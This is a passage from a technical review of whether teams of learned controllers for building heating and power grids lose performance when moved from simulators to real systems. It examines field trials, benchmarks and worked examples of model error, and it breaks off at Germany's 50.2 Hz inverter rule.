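This model represents AI through assumptions about operators, and no operator has a trained policy. Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one of four advantages: a wider choice of options, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a stronger preference for the best option. They varied the number of operators with the advantage from one to twelve of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting.

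Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. Operators without AI could move only to levels near their current one, while those with AI could jump to any level. When few operators could jump, total welfare climbed slowly towards its maximum and stayed there. When more could jump, welfare climbed faster, but in more of the runs it later fell to a much lower level. In the researchers' version of the original model, where every operator could jump, welfare never recovered in the runs where it settled at this lower level.

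The researchers' explanation is that an operator with a wide range of options occasionally makes a very bad choice by chance. The others then take turns responding, each within its own limits, and may be unable to make up for it. Operators with a narrow range of options make only small mistakes and act as a buffer. Every operator in the model simply calculates its payoffs from what the others last did. The model therefore contains nothing that corresponds to the popular account's explanation, in which operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

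Both documents state that the system performs well until a "critical mass" of operators has AI, but a threshold is not needed to explain the failures. Suppose each turn by an operator with AI has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a mistake that the others cannot undo. Over 1,000 turns, about 10% of runs would fail if these operators took a tenth of the turns, 39% if they took half and 63% if they took all of them. Failures rise steadily in this example, mostly because separate errors add up as operators with AI take more turns.

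The failure to recover is closer to a coordination failure. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority could repair the damage by moving several operators at once, which no operator can do alone. They did not simulate such an authority, so they could not measure how much welfare is lost through lack of coordination.

The model has little to do with sim-to-real degradation, because it contains no training simulator and no mismatch between simulation and reality. Its operators also pursue their own payoffs, unlike the agents in a cooperative team. It has no lines that can overload and no equipment that can fail, so it cannot reproduce a cascading blackout. Its most useful result is that the collapse disappeared when the researchers restricted operators with AI to small moves as well, although welfare then settled well below the level of the best runs.

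### Fragility that needs no team

Single agents can also lose much of their performance under disturbance, so a large loss alone does not show that coordination failed. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tests a single agent that manages congestion on a transmission grid simulated in Grid2Op. Under one type of disturbance, all three measures of its performance fell below 30% of their normal values. Under another, one of those measures, the reward per action, rose above 120% of normal, so the effect depended heavily on the type of disturbance even with a single agent.

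A failure that involves teammates may still have an individual cause. In Overcooked, a simulated cooking game in which agents share a kitchen, agents from separately trained teams often do badly when paired with each other. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tested whether this happens because each team develops its own habits. It trained agents on a broader range of situations in the game, without teaching them anything about other teams' habits. In one kitchen layout, ordinary agents averaged 163 points with their own partners. The broadly trained agents scored higher than that with their own partners and averaged 140 with strangers. Most of the original loss therefore came from unfamiliar situations that arose when agents played with new partners.

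The same method could separate the two causes in a building. Engineers would train a second team with the same simulator physics but a wide range of starting temperatures, damper positions and loads, then expose both teams to the same mismatch. If the second team lost much less performance, unfamiliar states would explain most of the first team's loss. If both lost about the same, the engineers would still need to compare the team with a single controller before attributing the loss to coordination.

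Two experiments described earlier come closer to isolating the effect of coordination than any of the large studies. Tessera and colleagues changed only the partners, so the fall in scores came from reliance on teammates, and Ortmann and colleagues compared the same inverters with and without messages. But the first used a simple simulated game, and the second had no trained policies. Neither shows a small modelling error causing a trained team to fail.

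## Evidence from buildings

Almost all the evidence on multi-agent control of buildings comes from simulations. Of the 34 multi-agent studies that Wang, Ren and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested their agents only in simulation. The exception, by Blad and colleagues, was a laboratory test in which three agents ran an underfloor heating system. *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) reports that these agents reduced temperature swings by 43% to 63% and costs by 14% to 16% compared with a conventional controller. But the agents had learned from measurements of the conventional controller in operation, so the test doesn't show how much performance agents lose when they move from a simulator to a real system.

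Most of the simulated studies also model little coupling between rooms. Only 11 of the 34 simulate the temperatures of several zones inside one building, and nine of those have six zones or fewer. The two largest teams have 96 and 100 agents, but each agent controls a separate building that the simulator treats as a single room, so one agent's heating does not warm another agent's space.

Field trials are rare for single controllers too. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that only 4% of 2,892 papers on these two methods for heating and cooling described trials in real buildings. They reviewed 104 field papers and judged that 71% of the demonstrations used procedures that could make performance estimates unreliable. The procedures they examined include the choice of baseline,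 the share of the building under control and the length of the test. In the remaining 29%, the duration-weighted average cost saving was 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings.

These averages are near the lower end of the 10% to 50% energy savings that Wang, Ren and colleagues quote for single-agent simulations. This comparison suggests that a field saving of 50% or more needs careful checking. It does not measure sim-to-real degradation, because the field trials included model predictive control, measured cost savings instead of energy savings, and used different buildings and baselines.

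Savings of 13% to 16% can also cover only limited installation costs, which just 13 of the 104 papers report or discuss. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues needed about two days of engineering to fit a model for the learning controller and about five for model predictive control. Model predictive control saved 18.1% of the energy, about as much as the learning controller.

### Eighteen rooms in Syracuse

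Wang, Ren and colleagues also ran a team of 18 agents in a commercial building in Syracuse, New York. Each agent controlled one of 18 rooms on four floors, including offices, conference rooms, corridors and lobbies. Water running through ceiling panels heated or cooled these rooms. Every 15 minutes, each agent chose how much heat its panel should deliver. A formula converted that choice into a water flow and then a valve position. A separate system supplied fresh air under its usual controls.

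Each agent observed seven quantities for its own room: the temperature, the heat supplied with the fresh air, the outdoor temperature, the sunshine, the occupancy and two numbers that encode the time of day. It also received these readings from every adjoining room, including those directly above and below. The agents therefore had more information during operation than agents that rely only on their own sensors.

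They trained in a digital twin, a neural network fitted to 21 months of measurements from the building. The network's structure lets heat pass only between adjoining rooms, from the warmer to the cooler, and the measurements determine how easily it passes. When the network predicted each temperature from its own earlier predictions, its average error ranged from about 0.6 °C in one room to 1.4 °C in a conference room.

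The trial lasted 42 days, from 12 January to 22 February 2026. The agents and the building's baseline controller took turns from day to day, so both ran in similar weather. The table groups the results by outdoor temperature and solar radiation. "Violation" is the average amount by which room temperatures were outside their limits.

| Outdoor temperature (°C) | Solar radiation (W/m²) | Baseline load (kW) | Agents' load (kW) | Saving | Baseline violation (°C) | Agents' violation (°C) |
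|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −17.5 to −12.5 | Up to 400 | 584 | 328 | 44% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| −12.5 to −7.5 | Up to 400 | 622 | 312 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| −12.5 to −7.5 | 400 to 800 | 554 | 360 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| −7.5 to −2.5 | Up to 400 | 508 | 318 | 37% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| −7.5 to −2.5 | 400 to 800 | 573 | 272 | 52% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| −2.5 to 2.5 | Up to 400 | 670 | 203 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
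| 2.5 to 7.5 | Up to 400 | 281 | 135 | 52% | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The agents cut energy use by 35% to 70%, depending on the weather. Comfort was worse in six of the seven groups, and the average violation roughly doubled in the five coldest groups. The researchers call this loss of comfort modest and attribute it partly to faulty panels and partly to the reward, which lets agents accept some discomfort to save energy. The part caused by the reward is not sim-to-real degradation. Excluding the four rooms whose discomfort the researchers blame on the faults, the average violation was 0.32 °C under the baseline and 0.49 °C under the agents.

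The 70% figure depends on unusual behaviour by the baseline controller. Near freezing, it used more heat than at −15 °C and kept the rooms less comfortable than in any other weather. If its load had been midway between those in the neighbouring groups with similar sunshine, the saving would have been about 48%. Savings in the other six groups were 35% to 52%.

Even these savings are hard to explain from the building's heat balance. A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. At 21 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors, lowering every room's temperature by 1 °C would save only about 3%. If the rooms were nearly as warm under the agents as under the baseline, the building must have lost nearly as much heat, and some heat source had to replace it.

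There are at least three possible explanations. The baseline may have wasted energy by heating and cooling at the same time, in which case the saving is real. The fresh-air system may have supplied more heat on the agents' days, in which case the whole building saved less than the panels did. The daily alternation may also have favoured the agents. If they let the walls and floors cool during their day, the baseline controller had to use extra heat to rewarm them the next day. Running each controller for a week at a time and metering all heat entering the building would help separate these explanations.

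Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute the savings to two strategies the agents learned. The agents began heating before people arrived, and on the third floor they gave extra heat to a central room, from which it spread to the five rooms around it. These strategies change when and where heat enters the building but would not by themselves greatly reduce how much it loses. The second strategy is still useful evidence about coordination, since it suggests that the agents could exploit the flow of heat between real rooms after learning about it in an imperfect model. The trial did not include a single controller for all 18 rooms or agents trained separately, so it can't show how much coordination contributed.

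### The simulated saving in Boston

The same agent design saved much less in simulation (15.7%) than in the Syracuse trial, but the two results are not directly comparable. The simulated result comes from a different building, in Boston, where five agents controlled the ceiling panels in five offices. It covers 114 days between April 2024 and June 2025, whereas the Syracuse trial took place entirely in winter.

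In Boston, the agents also improved comfort, reducing the average cumulative temperature violation by 79%, from 7.57 °C to 1.60 °C. A team that uses some of its heat to improve comfort will save less than one that lets comfort decline.

The Boston comparison also uses simulated results for the agents but real measurements for the baseline controller. If the simulated rooms need slightly less heat than the real ones, the agents appear to save energy even when they control the heating no better than the baseline. Running the baseline controller in the same simulator would have removed this bias, because the simulator's error would then affect both controllers.

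To find the forecast error for Syracuse, the researchers would have to run its 18 agents in the model of the building, using the weather and occupancy recorded during the trial, and compare the results with the agents' performance in the real building. To find the shortfall, they would also have to compare the agents with a team trained on a more accurate model.

### A fault that affected the floor above

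Four rooms in the Syracuse building (3, 13, 17 and 18) often had temperatures outside their limits. The problem began with the ceiling panels in rooms 3 and 13. The valves opened to provide heating, but the measured load fluctuated between heating and cooling, even with a valve fully open, and both rooms stayed cold. Wang, Ren and colleagues suspect short circuits in the water system or leaks through the panels.

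Rooms 17 and 18 are directly above room 13, and heat passes through the floor between them. The agents had learned in training that heating one room also warms the rooms next to it. According to the researchers, the agents responded to the cold in room 13 by adding heat to the two rooms above. Rooms 17 and 18 then overheated, while room 13 stayed too cold.

The researchers conclude that the hardware was at fault, not the agents or their training model. They describe the response as physically logical, since heat from above would have helped room 13. Repairing the panels would be the obvious remedy, because no controller can make a broken panel heat a room.

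But the fault was also a model mismatch. The neural network predicted room temperature from the heat that each panel delivered, and in training each agent received exactly the amount it requested. In the building, delivery depended on a valve and a panel. A faulty panel broke the link between requested and delivered heat, and no part of the simulator represented that link. More measurements from the same building would not have corrected this, because the network learned only how a room responds to the heat it receives. It could have learned that correctly even if the fault had been present throughout the 21 months of data.

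Partial observability made the fault harder to handle. The agents observed room 13's temperature but not its valve position or the heat from its panel. A cold room with a broken panel could therefore look the same to the agents upstairs as one with a working panel, which would soon warm up by itself. The building's control system recorded valve positions and panel loads, which the researchers used to diagnose the fault. Agents given the same data could have learned to recognise a broken panel if some panels had failed in training.

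Much of the cold in room 13 was probably unavoidable, like the cold behind a valve stuck shut, and so is not part of the shortfall. But the panels upstairs worked, and agents that recognised the fault could have kept rooms 17 and 18 comfortable without making room 13 much colder than it already was. If the researchers' account is right, the overheating upstairs is a loss caused by how the trained agents responded to a mismatch.

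The incident follows the first three steps of the cascade argument. A mismatch affected one agent's actions, heat flow carried the effect to other rooms, and agents there responded as they had learned to in training. The fourth step is missing because extra heat from rooms 17 and 18 would warm room 13, reducing the original deviation instead of enlarging it. The researchers do not report that the disturbance spread further or kept growing, or that the same fault in room 3 disturbed its neighbours.

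It is also possible that the agents did not cause the overheating. All four rooms also performed poorly under the baseline controller, which had not learned to heat one room for the benefit of another. Rooms 17 and 18 are conference rooms with irregular occupancy, and the model's predictions for them were among its worst. A crowded meeting could overheat such a room without any heat from neighbouring rooms.

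The trial's records could show whether the cold in room 13 caused rooms 17 and 18 above it to overheat. The agents chose actions deterministically in the building, so the same observations should always produce the same requests for heat. The researchers could rerun the policies for rooms 17 and 18 on the recorded observations, replacing only room 13's temperature with a normal one. A large drop in the requested heat would mean the cold room was the cause, while little change would mean the overheating had another explanation.

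### Failures of sensors and networks

Most of the control failures in Syracuse came from the building's sensors and communications, not from the policies. Some sensors lost power, and sometimes the cloud service that relayed their readings stopped working, so the agents acted on invalid observations. Sharing readings between rooms can spread these errors. In the best-connected part of the building, seven agents used each room's readings, so one failed sensor could affect all seven.

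Other failures came from BACnet, the protocol that the building's devices use to exchange data. It handles requests in sequence, and when several programs tried to read or write at once, errors interrupted the control loop. Wang, Ren and colleagues suggest redesigning the software so that requests no longer collide.

The trial had no automatic backup controller. When communication or execution errors affected a day, the researchers manually returned the building to the baseline controller and excluded that day from the results. This is reasonable for testing how well the policies work with functioning equipment, but the savings and comfort figures provide little information about the reliability of the whole system, which also matters to a building owner.

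Another experiment tested how much the agents depend on knowing future temperature limits. It used the simulated Boston building, where occupants can change their thermostats. All the agents knew the current limits, and some also received the limits for the previous or the next two hours.

| Information about temperature limits | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Current limits only | Poor: the agents could not meet the requirements adequately |
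| Current limits and the previous two hours | Better, but the agents reacted late to changes |
| Current limits and the next two hours | Best, with substantially fewer violations |

Panels that use water take time to warm a room, so an agent that receives a new setting only when it takes effect will reach it late. The agents behind the 15.7% saving received the limits for the next two hours, which in a real building would require knowing in advance when somebody would adjust a thermostat. A forecast could provide some of this information, but it would sometimes be wrong. The Syracuse building avoided the problem because its settings followed a fixed timetable, so the agents could use the time of day instead.

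### Single agents trained on inaccurate models

Single-agent trials can show how much model error an ordinary heating or cooling task tolerates, though they cannot reveal coordination failures. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), a summary from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, describes a direct test by Matthew Kerr, Bianca Howard and their colleagues, who built four EnergyPlus models of one test house. The models had different insulation and air leakage, so their rates of heat loss differed from one another by roughly 30%. The researchers trained agents on each model, then tested them in simulation and in the real house.

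All the agents kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint in both settings. They had learned different strategies, but each was good enough for this task. The real house also had more thermal mass than any of the models, so it needed more heat to warm by one degree. The agents had not encountered this mismatch in training, but it did not harm their temperature control.

The explanation is feedback. If the real house loses heat faster than the simulated one, its temperature falls sooner, so the agent turns on the heating sooner. The agent has time to respond because, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out, room temperatures change slowly enough to leave several minutes between actions.

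The error in thermal mass also happened to be in the safer direction, because the real house had more mass than the simulator assumed. With more mass, the same burst of heat changes the temperature less, which lowers the loop gain. If the house had less mass than assumed, its temperature would swing further after each action. The Columbia test is therefore stronger evidence that control works when the simulator underestimates thermal mass than when it overestimates it. A temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint also does not show whether the four strategies used the same amount of energy.

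Silvestri and colleagues reported energy figures from a trial in which one agent controlled the cooling of a 23-square-metre office in a research building near Zurich. Every five minutes, the agent set the valve that sends cold water through pipes in the concrete ceiling. It was trained on a model with only two heat stores, one for the room and one for the ceiling. Unlike EnergyPlus, the model left out heat from people, lights and equipment. The researchers fitted it to two weeks of measurements. In a later week, its root-mean-square error was 0.59 °C. It missed sharp rises in temperature on some afternoons, probably caused by people's appliances and lights.

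The researchers first compared the agent with conventional controllers in the model, then ran it and the best rule-based controller in the office.

| Change from the rule-based controller | In the training simulator | In the real office |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for cooling | 15% lower | About the same on average |
| Temperature violations | 20% to 26% lower, across three rule-based controllers | 68% lower |

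The simulator overestimated the energy saving and underestimated the improvement in comfort, possibly because the real office received more afternoon heat than the simulated one. Opening the valve wider in response would protect comfort but use more cooling. If so, the mismatch shifted the balance between the agent's two objectives but did not make the agent fail.

However, the physical comparison is weak. The rule-based controller ran for only six days in June 2023, while the agents ran in July and August. To correct for weather, the researchers multiplied each day's results by the ratio of the average outdoor temperature to that day's temperature, and made a similar adjustment for solar radiation. The solar adjustment alone doubles the recorded violations on a day with half the average sunshine, although such a day does not necessarily produce half as much discomfort. The temperature ratio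 also depends on the scale used. A day at 30 °C, compared with an average of 25 °C, gives a factor of 0.83 in Celsius but 0.90 in Fahrenheit. The true improvement in comfort could therefore be considerably smaller or larger than 68%.

Two events during the trial are informative even without a baseline. Midway through, the building's operators lowered the cooling water from 19 °C to 18 °C, which raised the available cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. The researchers trained a new agent for the changed system, so the trial does not show how the old one would have performed. On another day, somebody opened a door to a cooler room, the office temperature fell sharply, and the agent closed the valve. The model did not include doors opening, but the agent could respond to the measured drop in temperature without information about its cause.

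The agent lost its connection in this building too, and the researchers excluded days with 2.5 hours or more of lost connection. Whenever the connection failed, an automatic backup kept the office running by returning control to the building's default system. The Syracuse trial needed manual intervention to do this.

Two other trials also suggest that agents can tolerate imperfect building models. Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) ran an agent in a real building for one week. It saved energy while keeping the building comfortable, and they concluded that simple models might be enough for training. The agent in the underfloor heating trial by Manjavacas and colleagues coped with a digital twin that misjudged solar heat.

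### When the baseline runs only in a simulator

Later work in the same Swiss building instead compared an agent running in the real office with two rule-based controllers running in a digital twin. In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025) trained the agent to imitate the existing rule-based controller and then let it continue learning in the office. They report that it used 40% less energy than the two simulated controllers, with 43% and 13% fewer temperature violations.

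The twin was accurate enough to make the energy result credible. In a check against the office, its simulated energy use was 37.4 kWh, compared with 37.9 kWh for the real system, and its average percentage error for energy was 7.4%, far below the reported saving. The comfort result is less certain because the twin's typical temperature error was 0.53 °C, which can easily change how often a room is outside a range only 2 °C wide. The 13% difference in violations could therefore come from the twin instead of the controllers.

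In *A scalable approach for real-world implementation of deep reinforcement learning controllers*, Coraci, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) moved an agent from this office to the one next door, which had a different ventilation arrangement, a façade with movable solar shading and a temperature range 2 °C higher. The agent kept learning after the move and used 6% to 40% less energy than several alternatives, which again ran in a digital twin. The experiment shows that a policy can be a useful starting point in a different room, but it does not show how well the original policy would have worked without further learning.

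Some engineers avoid the training simulator altogether. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system for cooling valves whose second-generation agent learns directly from the building's data, which removes the mismatch between a training simulator and the building. A separate component estimates the saving by modeling what would have happened without the agent, and that model can still be wrong.

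### Which tasks tolerate a wrong model

Keeping one room at a steady temperature seems to tolerate large errors in the predicted size of an effect, but an error in its direction would be much more serious. For example, Wang, Ren and colleagues tested a version of their Boston model without its physical constraints, and it predicted that more cooling would make several rooms warmer. They did not train agents on this version, but they expected such agents to learn to cool rooms that needed heating.

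A model's average error would not reliably reveal this problem. Removing the constraints raised the average error in one room only from 1.18 °C to 1.26 °C, although it roughly doubled the error in others. A model can predict temperatures fairly well by learning that cooling usually runs when rooms are warm, and still mispredict the effect of cooling. Engineers can test for this by changing one room's heating in the model and checking whether the predicted temperatures in that room and its neighbours move in the right direction.

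Tasks that require planning are also more sensitive to model errors. In demand response, a building changes its electricity use to help the grid, for example by switching off its heat pumps during the evening peak. The Columbia laboratory notes that model accuracy may matter more for demand response than for basic temperature control. An agent must decide in advance how much heat to store and estimate how long the building can go without heating, and both depend on the building's thermal mass.

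Suppose a house at 21 °C loses 4 kW of heat when it is 0 °C outside. The grid operator wants the heating off for two hours, but the house must not cool below 20 °C. The table shows approximate results for two values of thermal mass.

| Heat needed to warm the house by 1 °C | Time to cool from 21 °C to 20 °C without heating | Temperature after two hours without heating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kWh | 2 hours | 20.0 °C |
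| 4 kWh | 1 hour | 19.1 °C |

If the simulator uses 8 kWh and the real house needs only 4 kWh, the agent will not heat the house before the peak. After an hour it must either let the house become too cold or turn on the heating during the peak. It can measure the falling temperature, but by then it is too late to store cheap heat. If the simulator errs in the opposite direction, as in the Columbia test, the agent heats the house before the peak unnecessarily, which wastes energy but keeps the occupants comfortable.

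An error like this can also make a team of agents act in unison, like the ten home batteries in the earlier example. Suppose 20 rooms have their own heat pumps, and every agent trained on a model with twice the real thermal mass. All 20 rooms reach their lower temperature limit after about an hour, and the agents create a new peak in demand while the grid is still short of power. The Syracuse trial could not reveal this failure because its reward covered comfort, energy use and smooth operation but did not limit the building's total demand at any moment.

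## Evidence from power grids

There appears to be no published account of multiple learned controllers running a live public grid together. The Danish feeder test used real inverters, but they followed fixed rules. Researchers have studied learned grid control in simulators, including in some papers whose titles mention the real world. Physical evidence of the effects of inaccurate models comes from conventional equipment, mainly solar inverters. Several times in the past decade, large numbers of these inverters have responded to a disturbance in ways that engineers' studies had not predicted.

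### Seven training methods and a simple rule

In 2021, Wang, Xu and colleagues compared seven multi-agent training methods in their voltage-control environment, on networks with 6, 22 and 38 inverters. They then compared a team trained with MADDPG, one of the better methods, with two conventional approaches, droop control and optimal power flow. Optimal power flow is a central calculation that uses an exact model and every measurement to find the settings with the lowest losses.

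On the 33-bus feeder, all three approaches kept the voltage within limits at a bus that is hard to control, on one summer day and one winter day. The learned control lost less power than droop control but more than the central calculation. But on the 322-bus network, it moved reactive power in the wrong direction on the winter day, which increased both the losses and the voltage deviation. The researchers suspect that using one policy for all seasons caused this, possibly through relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent settles for an action that works passably with many of its teammates' actions instead of its part in the best combination of actions.

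The researchers concluded that the team of agents did not significantly outperform droop control and sometimes did worse. Their droop settings may not have been the best available, so a well-tuned rule might have done better still. One bus and two days on each network are too little to rank the approaches. The agents' wrong-way response is more informative because it occurred in the same simulator they were trained in. On a real feeder, engineers could easily have mistaken it for sim-to-real degradation.

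The researchers also tried three reward formulas for penalising voltage deviations. All had the same aim, but a different one worked best on each network. The ranking of training methods may also differ between tasks. MAPPO did poorly on these feeders but produced the best teams in a later benchmark of transmission grids.

### Switching lines and redispatching generation

In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) divided simulated transmission grids among teams of agents. They designed the benchmark with grid operators and built it on Grid2Op, from the French operator RTE. The agents act every five minutes in one of two tasks. In the switching task, they connect or disconnect lines and rearrange the connections inside substations to reroute power. In the redispatch task, they adjust generators, limit wind and solar output, and control any batteries.

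If a line stays overloaded for more than three steps, the simulator disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. The benchmark can therefore produce cascading line failures, which RAND's game between grid operators could not produce. An episode ends when demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. Survival is the fraction of the episode that the grid lasted. The table gives averages over two years of test data.

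| Controller | Survival when switching lines (14 substations, four-week episodes) | Survival when redispatching (118 substations, one-week episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Simple rule that reconnects lines where possible | Not reported | 0.34 |
| Team trained with MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Team trained with another method | 0.04 (QPLEX) | 0.25 (MASAC) |
| One agent with every measurement | 0.38 | 0.67 |

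A survival of 0.79 means the small grid lasted about 22 of 28 days on average. The large grid lasted about four of seven days under the MAPPO team.

Dividing control among several agents helped with switching. The grid lasted less than half as long under a single agent, which had more information but had to choose among the options for the entire grid. In redispatch, the single agent was still behind the team after 3 million training steps but did better after about 10 million. The redispatch team was only partly decentralised, because one member observed the whole grid and adjusted all the conventional generators. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well agents manage with local measurements.

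On the grid with 118 substations, training with MAPPO did not produce a team that could control switching. The number of ways to arrange a substation roughly doubles with each line, generator or load connected to it. Seven connections allow 63 arrangements, and one agent on the large grid had 65,706 possible actions. Marchesini and colleagues explain that useful sequences of actions are very rare among so many, and that some early mistakes can't be undone in time to save the grid. Penalties for overloads also arrive late and apply to the whole team, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions contributed to them.

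Their remaining explanation is that the agents fail to coordinate. An action that relieves the lines in one agent's zone often overloads distant lines, which did not happen on the small grid. The experiments do not separate this problem from the other difficulties. In the group's earlier work, a single agent with every measurement also failed to control switching on the large grid, so dividing control among agents can't be the only obstacle.

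Adding explicit safety limits to the training reduced survival further. On the small grid, survival fell from 0.79 to 0.19 when the limits covered unmet demand and isolated areas, and to 0.04 when they covered overloaded lines. The agents trained with limits on overloaded lines did worse than a controller that never acts.

These figures measure how hard the task is to learn, not sim-to-real degradation, because the agents trained and ran in the same simulator. That simulator omits fast transients and the detailed behaviour of inverters and protection equipment. Marchesini and colleagues state that agents trained on the benchmark cannot be deployed directly on operational grids.

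### Wrong models and an operator's own model

*Deep reinforcement learning based voltage control revisited* uses numerical experiments to measure how inaccuracies in a simulated grid affect what an agent learns. It also examines training techniques that help a policy perform well despite those inaccuracies, and warns that a wrong model can lead to suboptimal control. Because the experiments concern a learning agent in simulation, they bear on the first step of the cascade argument but don't show whether errors spread through a team.

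*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), by researchers at New Mexico State University and ISO New England, looks at learned control from an operator's point of view. ISO New England runs the transmission grid in six US states. The researchers tested learned voltage control on a standard 14-bus network, a 200-bus model of an Illinois grid and ISO New England's own node-breaker model. "Real-world" in the title refers to this last model, not to control of the live grid.

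A node-breaker model represents the individual switches and circuit breakers inside each substation, whereas research networks usually treat a substation as one or two points, called buses. The extra detail matters when the grid's layout changes, because opening a breaker can split one bus into two with different voltages. A policy network that expects a fixed list of buses then has no input for the new one, and the effects of its actions may also change. The study identifies model fidelity and layout changes as central issues and concludes that AI methods need to advance before they can deal with the complexity of modern power systems.

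### A virtual power plant in two simulators

*LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) gives a clearer measure of how a change of model affects a learned energy controller. It tested a virtual power plant, a group of small resources that one operator runs together. The plant combined 1,200 kW of solar panels, an 1,800 kWh battery, electric-car chargers and air conditioning in a business park.

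The researchers trained their controllers in a fast simulator that represents the park as a single point and only adds up the power entering and leaving. Without further training, they then ran the controllers in OpenDSS, a second simulator that calculates power flow along the three phases of a distribution feeder. OpenDSS added energy losses, voltage differences along the feeder, limits on line capacity and imbalance between the phases. If a command would have broken a voltage or capacity limit, the researchers' program scaled back all the controllable resources until the limit held.

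The table compares four controllers over 300 scenarios, each covering 12 hours. Costs are in Chinese yuan, and the last column counts the five-minute steps in which a controller requested something the feeder could not deliver.

| Controller | Cost in the fast simulator | Cost in OpenDSS | Increase | Undeliverable requests, out of 144 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end learner, which sets every power level itself | 33,785 | 37,816 | 11.94% | 26.8 |
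| Learned coordinator with an optimiser below it | 30,685 | 33,515 | 9.23% | 11.2 |
| Conventional optimiser alone | 31,954 | 34,172 | 6.94% | 9.4 |
| Proposed method: a trained language model with an optimiser below it | 30,942 | 32,679 | 5.62% | 5.2 |

In the proposed method, a language model chooses a conservative, balanced or proactive mode for each resource every half hour. An optimiser then calculates the power levels every five minutes from current measurements and forecasts. If the battery holds less energy than planned, the next calculation accounts for the shortfall, much as a local control loop corrects for an error in its model.

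The percentages measure forecast errors, not shortfalls in performance. Some of the increase was probably unavoidable, since a feeder with losses has to import more energy under any controller. The conventional optimiser's cost rose by almost 7% even though it was not trained in the fast simulator.

The end-to-end learner's extra 5 percentage points are better evidence of dependence on the training model. It was trained without voltage or line limits, and in OpenDSS it requested more power than the network could deliver in nearly a fifth of steps. OpenDSS cut its requests by 1,348 kWh per scenario, compared with 412 kWh for the optimiser. Energy that doesn't reach a car or battery on time is either delivered later, often at a higher price, or never delivered. The learner left 393 kWh of car charging undelivered, more than four times as much as the optimiser.

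The learner already cost 1,831 yuan more than the optimiser in the fast simulator. In OpenDSS the gap was 3,644 yuan, so about half of it was not caused by the change of simulator.

The size of the increase is also a poor basis for choosing a controller, because the learned coordinator's cost rose by more than the optimiser's but was still lower in OpenDSS. The learned coordinator used the same kind of optimiser as the proposed method, so having an optimiser below the learned layer was not enough to keep the increase small. He, Gao and colleagues attribute much of their method's advantage to judging each decision by its effects over two hours instead of half an hour. When they removed this feature, costs in OpenDSS rose by nearly 3%. In very hot conditions, when there was little room to delay air conditioning, they found no detectable improvement over the optimiser.

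The end-to-end learner was a single policy controlling all four resources, and the proposed method also made decisions centrally, so the test does not compare a team of controllers with a single one. The two simulators also shared assumptions about the battery, the cars and the building, so the test could not reveal errors in those parts of the model.

### When the battery or the grid is missing from the model

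An agent with a wrong battery model can lose money on a trade that looks sensible. Suppose it buys 10 kWh at €0.20 per kWh and uses it later instead of buying electricity at €0.30 per kWh. The table shows the result for different values of round-trip efficiency, the share of the stored energy that comes back out.

| Round-trip efficiency | Energy recovered | Gain or loss on the trade |
|---|---|---|
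| 100% | 10 kWh | €1.00 gain |
| 80% | 8 kWh | €0.40 gain |
| 65% | 6.5 kWh | €0.05 loss |
| 50% | 5 kWh | €0.50 loss |

An agent trained with a perfectly efficient battery would make this trade in all four cases. At 80% efficiency the trade is still the right decision, although it earns less than expected, but at 65% the agent should have done nothing.

*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) studies this kind of mismatch on a microgrid with one solar unit, one load and one battery. The method changes the reward during training to discourage actions that lead to situations unlikely on the target system. It also uses a second neural network, trained on records of normal operation, to remove noise and bias from sensor readings. The paper reports energy cost savings of up to 2.6% when battery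 efficiency was 80%, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%.

The benefit did not rise steadily with the size of the error, and the "up to" figures are the best results. The researchers describe the outcome as reliable transfer from simulation to reality, but the use of ten random seeds and three battery efficiencies suggests that the "real" microgrid was a second version of the simulation. The study also could not test coordination because it had only one battery.

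Some training environments leave out the grid. *AutoB2G* (Zhang, Sethuvenkatraman and colleagues, 2026) connected the CityLearn building simulator to programs that calculate voltages on the surrounding network, to show how building agents affect a grid that their reward ignored. With one training method, agents rewarded only for building goals had a voltage violation rate of 6.6%, compared with 2.1% for agents whose reward included the grid. With a second method, the rates were 1.1% and 0.1%.

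All four rates were far below the baseline's 35.2%, even for agents that were not rewarded for protecting the grid. The agents may have protected it largely by leaving buildings cold, which is a problem with the reward rather than the model of the buildings. They cut electricity use by 20% to 32%, and lower demand raises the voltage on a heavily loaded feeder. The average shortfall below the lower temperature limit rose from 0.2 °C under the baseline to between 3.1 °C and 7.3 °C under the agents.

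### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

The equipment in the grid events described below followed conventional rules, usually a fixed threshold for disconnecting, and no learned controller caused any of the events. They show that a shared error can affect a whole fleet of devices at once, but not how learned agents would behave.

In the German case, engineers discovered a danger before it caused a blackout. Frequency on the European grid is normally close to 50 Hz and rises when generation exceeds demand. Germany's earlier connection rules required solar inverters on the low-voltage network to disconnect immediately if the frequency exceeded 50.2 Hz. This made little difference while there were few solar panels, because disconnecting them would have removed only a little surplus power.

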